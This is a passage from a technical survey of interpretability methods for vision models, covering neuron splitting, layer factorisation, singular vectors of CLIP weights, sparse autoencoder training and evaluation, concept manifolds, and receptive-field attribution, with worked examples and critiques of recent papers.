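Scores based on CLIP are also imperfect. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, such as those in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. Clustering by contributions can wrongly split one concept in two, because a network may build it along two paths, as InceptionV1 does with left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

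*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a score for deciding which neurons are worth splitting. Gupta and Kumar use CLIP embeddings to cluster the 50 image patches that activate a channel most. They then multiply three numbers, which measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match class labels, and how clearly each matches one text description. In ResNet-50, channels in the last stage scored higher than those in the stage before.

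Each number is meant to be compared with its chance value, but this comparison doesn't work for cluster separation. Gupta and Kumar produce the chance values by rotating the data, which leaves every distance unchanged. The rotated data are therefore exactly as well clustered as the original, and the number stays near 0.5 for any channel. The score is still usable as a rough ranking, but that ranking depends on the class labels and the text descriptions.

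### Rewriting a channel as several

*PURE* groups images but doesn't create new units that a researcher could visualise or switch off. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead change the network's weights to split one channel into several while keeping the output the same.

They use class labels to find the channels. A channel is a candidate if, for at least two classes, it supplies more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of the class's images. For each class, they average the contributions from the layer below, and they treat the channel as polysemantic if the two averages have a cosine similarity under 0.5. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 was a candidate for digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its averages for those classes had a similarity of 0.47.

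Suppose that channel receives three inputs, each with weight 1, from a unit that detects digits, a unit that detects florets, and a unit that both classes share. The first new channel keeps the digit and shared inputs, with weights (1, 0, 1), and the second keeps the floret and shared inputs, with weights (0, 1, 1). Their sum counts the shared input twice, so subtracting a third, residual channel with weights (0, 0, 1) restores the original (1, 1, 1).

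Across all the channels that met the definition, a new channel's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original channel's level for images of its own class, and −9% or −21% for images of the other class. The residual stayed near zero. These figures come from images not used for the split. The method handles only two concepts at a time and misses mixtures within one class.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. It collects the patch vectors or tokens that activate a neuron most, computes each one's contributions from the layer below, and scales them to length 1. HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, then leaves out ambiguous points and finds dense groups, each of which gets its own subunit.

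The subunits divide the original weights. If one group's average contribution from an input clearly exceeds the others', its subunit takes the whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally. With a margin of 0.5, for example, the weight of an input with average contributions of 0.8 and 0.1 goes to the first subunit, since half of 0.8 is more than 0.1, while the weight of an input with averages of 0.5 and 0.4 is shared. In the clock example, the subunits would have weights (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), which add up to the original without a residual channel.

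Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits were among the most monosemantic features they compared, on several models including DINOv2. The subunits leave the network's output unchanged by construction, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations it replaces.

Both rewriting methods stay exact by adding the new channels back together before the next layer, so later layers receive the same mixed signal as before. If the clock-and-cauliflower channel feeds a later neuron with weight 0.5, both of its parts do too. Splitting therefore separates a channel's incoming connections but not its outgoing ones, which limits how well a researcher can trace concepts forwards. The researcher can still see which part was active on a particular image.

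The rewriting methods also cannot combine the pieces of a concept that the network spreads over many neurons. Splitting each of those neurons would repeatedly return fragments of the same concept. The vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues do combine all of a layer's channels, but each search starts from one neuron, so searches from different neurons can produce nearly the same vector.

### Factorising a whole layer

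To find a layer's concepts in one search, researchers take all its patch vectors together. They stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$ and look for two smaller matrices with

$$X \approx U V^{\top},$$

where the columns of $V$ are concept vectors and each row of $U$ lists how strongly one patch shows each of them. Without further constraints there are endless solutions, so the method's constraints determine which concepts it finds.

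In a layer with two neurons, a patch showing fur might have activations (1, 0), a patch showing a wheel (0, 1), and a patch showing both (1, 1).

| Method | What it assumes | Concept vectors it finds |
|---|---|---|
| k-means with three clusters | Each patch shows exactly one concept | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation with two concepts | Concepts add to the activations and never subtract | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
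| Singular vectors | Concepts are at right angles, with strengths of either sign | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) |

K-means treats the combination "fur and wheel" as a separate concept. The singular vectors reconstruct the data perfectly, but one represents "fur plus wheel" and the other "fur minus wheel". Singular vectors must also be orthogonal, which is a strong restriction because concepts in superposition cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

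Non-negative matrix factorisation finds the right concept vectors here because some patches show only fur or only a wheel. If the only patches were (2, 1) and (1, 2), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rebuild them exactly, but so would (2, 1) and (1, 2) themselves, and there would be no way to tell from the data which pair was right. The method also requires non-negative activations, which a ReLU guarantees, but a transformer's tokens can contain negative values. Semi-non-negative factorisation drops this requirement by allowing negative numbers in the concept vectors, but Bağcı and colleagues list it as unstable, meaning that repeated runs can give different concepts.

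Automatic concept discovery used several methods before SAEs became common. ACE (2019) cut pictures into segments and clustered the segments by their activations. ICE (2021) replaced clustering with non-negative factorisation, and CRAFT (2023) also factorised an earlier layer to break a concept into parts. Dictionary learning allows more concepts than neurons but requires each patch to use only a few concepts.

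### Singular vectors of the weights

All these methods depend on the images that go in, and a concept that the images don't show cannot come out. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, instead factorise the weights of CLIP's vision transformer. An attention head decides how much each token takes from the others, and multiplies what it takes by a fixed matrix. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into pairs of directions, so that a token $x$ contributes

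$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x \cdot u_i)\, v_i,$$

where $u_i$ is a reading direction, $v_i$ is the matching writing direction and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link. Each head they studied has 64 such pairs.

The directions can also be named without images, because CLIP places text and pictures in the same space. An algorithm builds each writing direction from a few phrases in a large vocabulary, favoring phrases related to those it has already picked. For one direction, it picked "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another, it picked "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that the direction represents the number two.

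Gentile and colleagues tested whether the directions matter using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds often don't match the bird's habitat. They used a language model to pick out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, then set those directions' strengths to zero.

| Change to the model | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
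| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control makes this good evidence that the directions carry background information. However, the gain over removing whole heads is small, and a similar attempt to suppress unsafe content had little effect. With unsafe captions as queries, the right safe picture appeared in the top ten results in 29.5% of searches, up from 29.3%.

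Singular vectors can also mix unrelated concepts, as in the fur-and-wheel example. A head's writing directions must be at right angles to each other, so a head that moves more than 64 concepts, or overlapping ones, will have mixed singular vectors. The signs are also arbitrary, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, and the opposite of the "red" direction may be a concept as well. A classifier trained only on class labels also has singular vectors, but without a text encoder, someone would have to name them by looking at images.

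### Three methods compared on ResNet-50

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of finding concept vectors from activations: dictionary learning, an SAE, and bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two until there are enough clusters. They took one patch vector from each of 50,000 images, favouring patches that contributed to the class scores, and set the number of concepts to eight per channel.

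The table gives the relative error, which is the length of the part of a vector that a method fails to reconstruct, divided by the length of the original vector. Kim and colleagues left out dictionary learning in the last stage because of how much compute it needs.

| Layer | Concepts | Patch vectors per concept | Dictionary learning | SAE | Bisecting k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 24 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.37 |
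| 2.0 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 2.2 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 3.0 | 8,192 | 6 | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.56 |
| 3.2 | 8,192 | 6 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 3.4 | 8,192 | 6 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.66 |
| 4.0 | 16,384 | 3 | – | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 4.2 | 16,384 | 3 | – | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Bisecting k-means had the lowest error in six of the eight layers. It also used fewer concepts per patch than the SAE, about 27 against 91 in layer 3.2. Kim and colleagues therefore chose it for their concept graph. They also like that each of its vectors is an average of real activations, so a person can check a vector by looking at its nearest examples.

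The SAE results don't support a general conclusion about SAEs. In the first six layers, the SAE had a relative error above 1, which is worse than always outputting zero. This points to a fault in the training or set-up, since an SAE can output zero by setting all its weights and constants to zero. A shortage of data may be part of the cause. For a CLIP model in the same paper, Kim and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million patches. In the two layers where the SAE worked, it had a lower error than k-means but used more concepts per patch.

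The methods also computed their coefficients differently. The SAE used a single pass through its encoder. For the other two, Kim and colleagues seem to have used Lasso, which searches for the best sparse combination for each patch separately. A poor encoder would therefore raise the SAE's error even if its concept vectors were good.

The k-means errors may partly reflect memorisation. In the last stage, 50,000 vectors are shared among 16,384 clusters, or about three per cluster, so each centre partly memorises its members. Three unit vectors at right angles to one another have nothing in common, yet replacing each with their mean gives an error of only 0.82. That mean would not help at all with a new vector at right angles to all three. The reported errors of 0.51 and 0.61 are lower than 0.82, but Lasso can also combine many centres, so memorisation could explain more of the fit than this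 example suggests. Kim and colleagues mention no test on patch vectors held back from the clustering. Memorisation is less of a concern in the first stage, which has 24 vectors per cluster.

The k-means errors are large even at face value. An error of 0.69 leaves nearly half of the squared length unexplained, so a trace through layer 3.2 would miss much of what the layer contains.

A low error also doesn't show that a cluster stands for one concept. Kim and colleagues looked at three top concepts per method for the class "grasshopper", and found that the k-means examples clearly showed antennae, eyes and bodies, while the SAE's were harder to label. They presented this as an illustration and did not base their choice on it. Because each cluster has so few vectors, the patches nearest its centre are also likely to be the ones that produced it, which makes matching examples easy to get.

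## Training sparse autoencoders on a vision model

When Kim and colleagues compared methods on ResNet-50, their sparse autoencoder (SAE) did worse in six layers than a model that always outputs zero. Training an SAE involves more choices than clustering does, and a bad choice can spoil the dictionary without any obvious sign.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A common design is the TopK SAE, which allows only a fixed number of latents, $k$, to be active at once. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained such SAEs on three vision models. In their notation, an activation vector $x$ goes through four steps:

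$$\pi = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

The constant $b_d$ can capture what the layer's activation vectors all share. Each row of $W_e$ is one latent's reading direction, and $b_e$ sets its threshold. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a latent's writing direction, or decoder atom, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the active latents' atoms, each scaled by its latent's activation.

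Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

averaged over many vectors. The second term revives latents that have stopped activating. Training also keeps every decoder column at length 1, so that only $z$ expresses how strong a concept is.

In the earlier example with car (1, 0), cat (0.6, 0.8) and water (−0.6, 0.8), suppose that each latent reads and writes along its own concept's direction, the constants are zero, and $k$ is 1. A cat patch gives readings of 0.6, 1 and 0.28, so TopK keeps only the cat latent and reconstructs the patch exactly. A patch with both car and water, (0.4, 0.8), gives readings of 0.4, 0.88 and 0.4. TopK again keeps only the cat latent, although the patch contains no cat, and the reconstruction (0.53, 0.70) has a relative error of only 18%. A low error therefore doesn't show that the active latents match the concepts in the patch.

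### Training step by step

1. Choose the layer. The final layer is the easiest to connect to a model's outputs, because a linear classifier on top of it gives each latent a fixed weight for each class. Tracing concepts across layers requires a dictionary for every layer involved.
2. Choose between one vector per image and one per patch. Jacquier and colleagues used image embeddings, which summarise the whole picture in one vector. These need little storage, but everything in the picture competes for the same $k$ latents, and a latent doesn't show where its concept is. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used all 261 tokens that DINOv2 produces for a picture: 256 patches, a class token and four register tokens, which are extra tokens not tied to any place in the picture.
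3. Set the dictionary size. Jacquier and colleagues used 8,192 latents. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 for tokens of 768 numbers, or about 42 per dimension. A larger dictionary needs more data. Their 1.4 million images contain about 365 million tokens, or 11,000 per latent, whereas Kim and colleagues had only about three patch vectors per concept in the last stage of ResNet-50.
4. Set $k$. Fel and colleagues allowed an average of 8 active latents per token, and Jacquier and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 per image.
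5. Train on batches of vectors and count the latents that never activate.
6. Measure the reconstruction on images held back from training. The dictionary for DINOv2 explained over 88% of the variance. Without extra penalties, those of Jacquier and colleagues explained between 66% and 87%.

A latent that never makes the top $k$ is dead. It doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training has no signal for improving it. The auxiliary term provides that signal by using dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With this term, Jacquier and colleagues had between 0 and 200 dead latents out of 8,192, depending on the model, the images and $k$.

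Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing $k$ because allowing more active latents almost always lowers it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this on a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of those features well. On average, fewer than two features are present at a time. In the table, a feature counts as recovered if one of the SAE's atoms has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

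| $k$ | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. With 13 latents for about two features, it could rebuild the data from many combinations of wrong directions. Real vision models show a similar trade-off. In a ViT trained on class labels, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 increased explained variance from 78% to 84%, but Jacquier and colleagues found that the images activating each latent became much less alike.

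A large $k$ can also make rare latents unreliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and reworded texts without changing their meaning. A rare latent that was active on the original text stayed active on the reworded one 65% of the time at $k = 32$, but only 50% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Latents just above the cut-off were the most likely to drop out, because a small change in the input could put another latent's activation above theirs. For a vision model, the same test could use slightly cropped or brightened copies of a picture.

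### What the variants change

| Variant | What it changes | Purpose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths | Few active latents | Makes strengths too low |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each vector | Sparsity without a penalty | Gives simple and crowded patches the same limit |
| BatchTopK | Applies the limit to a whole batch | Lets crowded patches use more latents | A patch's latents depend on the rest of the batch during training |
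| Matryoshka | Makes the first latents reconstruct the data alone as well | Keeps broad concepts whole | Can merge related concepts |
| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time | Avoids counting overlaps twice | Needs one step per active latent |
| Archetypal | Builds atoms as weighted averages of real activations | Similar dictionaries from different runs | Excludes directions outside the data |

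Early SAEs usually used an L1 penalty, which makes the strengths of active latents too low. If one concept is present at strength 1 and its latent has strength $z$, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent's strength is 0.9 instead of 1, even if its direction is perfect. To measure this shrinkage, Bal kept the same latents active and searched for better strengths. In the L1 SAE, strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents, the average strength didn't change, so the strengths weren't systematically low. They weren't optimal either, since the error still fell by 65%.

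Matching pursuit (2025) replaces the single pass through the encoder with a loop. It picks the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. For the cat patch with $k = 2$, TopK keeps cat at 1 and car at 0.6, because the two directions overlap, and produces (1.2, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Training would tilt the reading directions to reduce this error. Matching pursuit picks cat and subtracts it, which leaves a remainder of zero. It still gets the car-and-water patch wrong, because cat again has the largest dot product at the first step.

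Archetypal SAEs (2025) restrict the atoms to the convex hull of the activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Fel and colleagues used k-means to summarise DINOv2's activations as 128,000 centroids, the rows of a matrix $C$, and wrote the dictionary as

$$D = SC,$$

where each row of $S$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights, so no atom can move away from the data. Like the cluster averages of O'Mahony and colleagues, the atoms will also contain whatever all the activations have in common.

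### What 32,000 latents found in DINOv2

Adding a linear layer to DINOv2's tokens turns it into a classifier, a segmentation model (which labels every patch) or a depth estimator. Fel and colleagues used this to find out which concepts each task relies on. If $d_i$ is the atom of latent $i$ and $w$ is the linear layer's weight vector for one output, they score the latent's importance as

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i \cdot w),$$

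its average activation times its effect on the output. These scores cover only the part of the activations that the dictionary reconstructs.

Classification used the widest range of latents. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents was active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They disappear when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. Attention makes this possible by mixing information between tokens. A heat map of an Elsewhere latent would suggest that the classifier relies on the background, although the evidence comes from the animal.

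The 50 latents most important for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects, such as animals' ears or the sides of towers, and their atoms formed a tight cluster.

Fel and colleagues altered pictures to remove visual cues, for example by blurring away shadows or keeping only sharp edges, and recorded how the latents important for depth responded. These latents fell into three main groups. One responded to converging lines, one to shadows and soft shading, and one to sudden changes in texture. Some latents responded to a mixture of cues. Painters use the same cues to suggest depth, and DINOv2 learned them without any depth measurements.

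Hundreds of other latents were active only on the register tokens. They represented properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. An SAE trained only on patches would have missed them.

### Different runs, different latents

SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents if they start from different random values. To detect this, a researcher can train two SAEs that differ only in their random seed and find each atom's closest match in the other dictionary. Fel and colleagues restricted their dictionaries to archetypal atoms to reduce this variation. Such restrictions make dictionaries more repeatable, but two runs can still learn the same wrong atoms.

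Another explanation, from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, is that several dictionaries may describe the same concept equally well. Suppose a layer represents hue as a circle in two dimensions, and each patch can use only one latent. Six atoms spaced 60 degrees apart then explain about 91% of the squared length on average. A second run could find the same six atoms rotated by 30 degrees, with the same error, but none of its atoms would have a cosine similarity above 0.87 with any atom from the first run. Both runs would have found the circle, so a researcher should compare the planes that the groups of atoms span.

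### Good scores from random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They first used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (a variant with a learned threshold for each latent) recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and recovered mostly the common directions.

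Nobody knows the true directions for real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One kind had fixed writing directions and another had fixed reading directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" kind, each writing direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In the table, the explained variance is for JumpReLU and the other rows are for BatchTopK.

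| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random writing directions | Random reading directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a language model's descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a known concept with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

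The detection test is the weakest. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance, so a high score is little evidence about the effect of training. The soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a great deal, which makes their results less damaging than they seem. An atom that starts at right angles to a concept can turn until its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6 and still meet the 0.8 limit. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance and the editing scores clearly dropped.

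Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. The same baselines are easy to train on a vision model, and a score that a half-random SAE can match is not evidence that the learned dictionary is good.

### Splitting and merging

The number of latents also affects which concepts an SAE finds. Suppose a patch showing an ordinary dog has activations (1, 0), a patch showing a poodle has (1, 1), and half of all dogs are poodles. With one latent for both, the best atom is about (0.85, 0.53), a mixture of "dog" and "poodle". With two latents and $k = 1$, the SAE can reconstruct every patch exactly by using (1, 0) for ordinary dogs and (0.71, 0.71) for poodles. The dog latent is zero on poodles because $k = 1$ keeps only the largest value, and the poodle latent's value is 1.41 while the dog latent's is 1.

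This second outcome is known as feature absorption. The dog latent's top images would all show dogs, with no sign that the latent misses half of them. A researcher can check for this by testing the latent on labelled pictures of every breed. A researcher can also train dictionaries of several sizes and look for an atom in a small dictionary that has several close matches in a larger one.

Matryoshka SAEs (2025) were designed to prevent absorption. Their loss sums the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries, for example the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. A dog latent among the first 2,000 has to activate on poodles too, because the poodle latent may not be in the smallest dictionary. But the smallest dictionary can then learn the mixture (0.85, 0.53), for the same reason as the single latent in the example. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka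 SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common directions than the other methods, but missed some of the most common ones.

### Atoms that match but never activate

Most comparisons between an SAE's latents and a known concept use only the latents' writing directions, so Bal checked whether the matched latents also activate. For each of the toy model's 22 well-represented features, he found the latent whose writing direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature, then fed in 500 examples that contained only that feature. In a degraded SAE with $k = 13$, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never activated, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in a well-trained SAE with $k = 4$.

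The paper's abstract describes the 77% as features that had passed the 0.90 similarity test, but the results don't support this. Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed, and SAEs with $k = 13$ recovered only 11% of the features on average. Most of the 17 were poor matches from the start. Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter control over rounding and the order of calculations. In the retrained degraded SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had a latent that never activated. The well-trained SAE again had 2 out of 22. The rate for the degraded SAE changed so much between runs that neither figure is a reliable estimate.

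The two cases in the well-trained SAE are more informative, because their similarities were above 0.999. In both, the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The matched atom pointed towards one of them, and its latent was active for that feature. The other feature gave a negative reading, which the ReLU turned into zero. The atom could still write this second feature when Bal set the atom's strength to a negative value. The output for that feature then rose 203 times as much as the other outputs moved in one case, and 310 times as much in the other.

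Bal's conclusion that better training cannot remove this kind of failure seems too strong. An SAE with 128 atoms has room for a second atom pointing the other way, and a search that ignores the sign could have missed it. The dictionary for DINOv2 contains such pairs, such as nearly opposite atoms for white shirts and black shirts. Taking the sign into account when matching would avoid the problem. It is also quick to run pictures of the concept through the encoder and count how often the matched latent activates. Bal also applied his audit to a published SAE for GPT-2, but only 7 of 83 concepts passed even a lower similarity threshold of 0.5, and the latent matched to one of those 7 never activated.

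### Directions, regions or curves

All these methods assume that a concept is a single direction, which some researchers doubt. Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, these directions are nearly orthogonal and rarely active. Fel and colleagues found several departures from this. Three of their latents were active across the whole dataset and marked whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Many atoms were also more similar to one another than random vectors would be. This similarity is weaker evidence about the model, because archetypal atoms are averages of real activations, so similar activations produce similar atoms.

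The hue circle is a concept manifold, a smooth curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the curve, and their strengths change smoothly along it. In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the curve, as the six hue atoms do. In dilution, which lies between these, many atoms overlap and no small group of them is enough to represent the curve.

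Five types of SAE trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B all showed dilution on concepts such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. They needed many more latents to represent each concept's curve than there are dimensions in the space containing it. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Viewed alone, each of these latents could be mistaken for a separate concept. The experiment did not cover vision models, but hue, orientation and viewing angle also vary continuously in images.

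Fel and colleagues propose another alternative for vision transformers, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a token is the sum of a few mixtures, each a weighted average of landmark points called archetypes. A token might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. A concept is an archetype or the region around it, and it has a maximum strength.

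The argument starts from attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors. The weights add up to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer then adds its heads' outputs together. If one head mixes (0, 0) with (2, 0) and another mixes (0, 0) with (0, 1), their possible sums fill a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, called a Minkowski sum. This accounts for the output of attention on a given picture. It doesn't show that the archetypes are the same for every picture, because the value vectors come from each picture's own tokens. A token also carries contributions from earlier layers and from steps other than attention.

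Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. In one test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. But those paths stay close almost inevitably, because they consist of short steps between real tokens, and a sum of sparse directions would also leave gaps along straight lines. In another test, about ten archetypes per picture reconstructed the picture's tokens as well as the SAE did. The archetypes had an advantage, since they were fitted to each picture while the SAE used one dictionary for all pictures.

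Several measurements could help to separate the three accounts.

| Measurement | Single direction | Curve | Region around archetypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the concept in otherwise identical pictures | Activations move along a line | Activations follow a curve, and may return to the start | Activations move between landmarks |
| Number of atoms needed to rebuild the concept | One | At least as many as the curve's space has dimensions | Several, with weights that add up to 1 |
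| Pushing the activations further along an atom | The concept keeps getting stronger | The activations leave the curve | The concept peaks at the landmark, then weakens |

The last measurement, like the TCAV score, is informative only if nonlinear layers follow, because a linear classifier's score rises at a constant rate along any direction with a positive weight.

Bhalla and colleagues add a test based on which latents are active together. They fit a model that estimates a coupling between each pair of latents, controlling for how often each is active and for indirect links through other latents. Positive couplings within a group suggest capture, strongly negative ones suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution. In Llama, grouping latents by their couplings correctly recovered the groups for colours, days and temperatures, whereas grouping them by the similarity of their atoms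 did not. However, negative couplings alone do not establish a curve. Cats and fire engines rarely share a patch, so their latents would have a negative coupling even if each concept were a single direction.

A clear curve would refute the idea that each direction is a separate concept, but not the formula for a sum of directions. A circle lies in a plane, and two directions with positive and negative strengths can describe every point in that plane. The Minkowski hypothesis has a similar ambiguity, because different sets of archetypes can produce the same activations. For example, a single head that mixed the rectangle's four corners would fill the same rectangle as the two heads did. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest looking beyond one layer's activations, to its attention weights and the layers before it.

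## Locating the image evidence behind a direction

To name a concept vector found without labels, researchers have to find what in the images activates it, usually by looking at the images or patches with the highest activations. This works when the vector is active in the same place as the evidence for it. In transformers, the activation can be far from the evidence, and researchers then have to trace it back to the pixels.

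### Top-activating images and patches

Researchers usually run a large set of images through the network, record a latent's activation on every patch, and view the images with the highest activations. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses such images to compare CLIP's neurons with SAE latents. The images for a latent shared one attribute, such as blond hair, a water background or writing in the picture, while those for a neuron mixed several. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the user instead selects patches in a picture, and the SAE finds similar examples in other images.

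If the ten images that most activate a latent all show knights, the latent could be responding to armour, horses or castles. Marking the most active patches narrows this down if the latent is localised, meaning active on the part of the picture that shows its concept. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives two examples of localised latents from layer 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14, one active on human faces and the other on frowning faces. Automatic text descriptions of latents often start from the same top images, so they have the same ambiguity when a latent is not localised.

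### How much of the picture a patch vector depends on

In a convolutional network, a patch vector depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. In late layers the field can cover the whole image, but most of the influence comes from a much smaller area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) called this area the effective receptive field and found that influence within the full field approaches a bell curve as layers are added.

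Central pixels influence the output more because they have more routes to it. For a single row of pixels, if each layer averages three neighbouring values, the output after two layers depends on five pixels with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. After 24 layers it depends on 49 pixels, but the weights have a standard deviation of only 4 pixels, so about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 17 pixels.

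A researcher can measure this in a real network by computing the size of the gradient of an activation $y$ with respect to each pixel $x_{u,v}$, $|\partial y / \partial x_{u,v}|$. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) did this for the central position in each stage of ResNet-50 and averaged the spread of these gradients over many images. The spread roughly doubled from one stage to the next, in line with the halving of the grid.

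An average of this kind describes a layer's typical reach. It doesn't identify the pixels that activated a latent in one particular picture. For that, Kim and colleagues, whose k-means concepts for ResNet-50 appeared earlier, use an instance-specific effective receptive field. For latent $k$ and image $I$ it is the map

$$\mathrm{iERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\},$$

where $z_k$ is the latent's activation and $A$ is the attribution of that activation to the pixel or patch $p$. The definition leaves the attribution method open, and Kim and colleagues use different ones for convolutional networks and transformers.

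### Sharing ratios in convolutional networks

The method for convolutional networks comes from Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*. Before the ReLU, a patch vector $v_j$ is a sum of contributions $\hat{v}_{i \to j}$, one from each position $i$ that the layer takes as input. The sharing ratio of position $i$ is

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\hat{v}_{i \to j} \cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}.$$

The ratios for each patch vector add up to 1. For example, if a patch vector is (3, 4) and three positions contribute (3, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −1), their ratios are 9/25 = 0.36, 20/25 = 0.80 and −4/25 = −0.16. The third ratio is negative because that position's contribution points partly against the patch vector.

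The ratios then carry the map up from the pixels, layer by layer:

$$\mathrm{iERF}_{v_j} = \sum_i \mu_{i \to j}\, \mathrm{iERF}_{v_i}.$$

A pixel's own map is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. In the example, suppose the first position's map is 0.7 at pixel A and 0.3 at pixel B, the second's is 0.2 at B and 0.8 at C, and the third's is 1 at C. The new map is the sum of these maps weighted by 0.36, 0.8 and −0.16, so it is 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.25 at A, 0.11 + 0.16 = 0.27 at B, and 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 at C.

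Other parts of the network need their own rules. Han and colleagues divide a layer's constants among the input positions in proportion to the lengths of their patch vectors. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel, so the credit goes to the position that supplied it. When a residual connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one, the map includes both branches.

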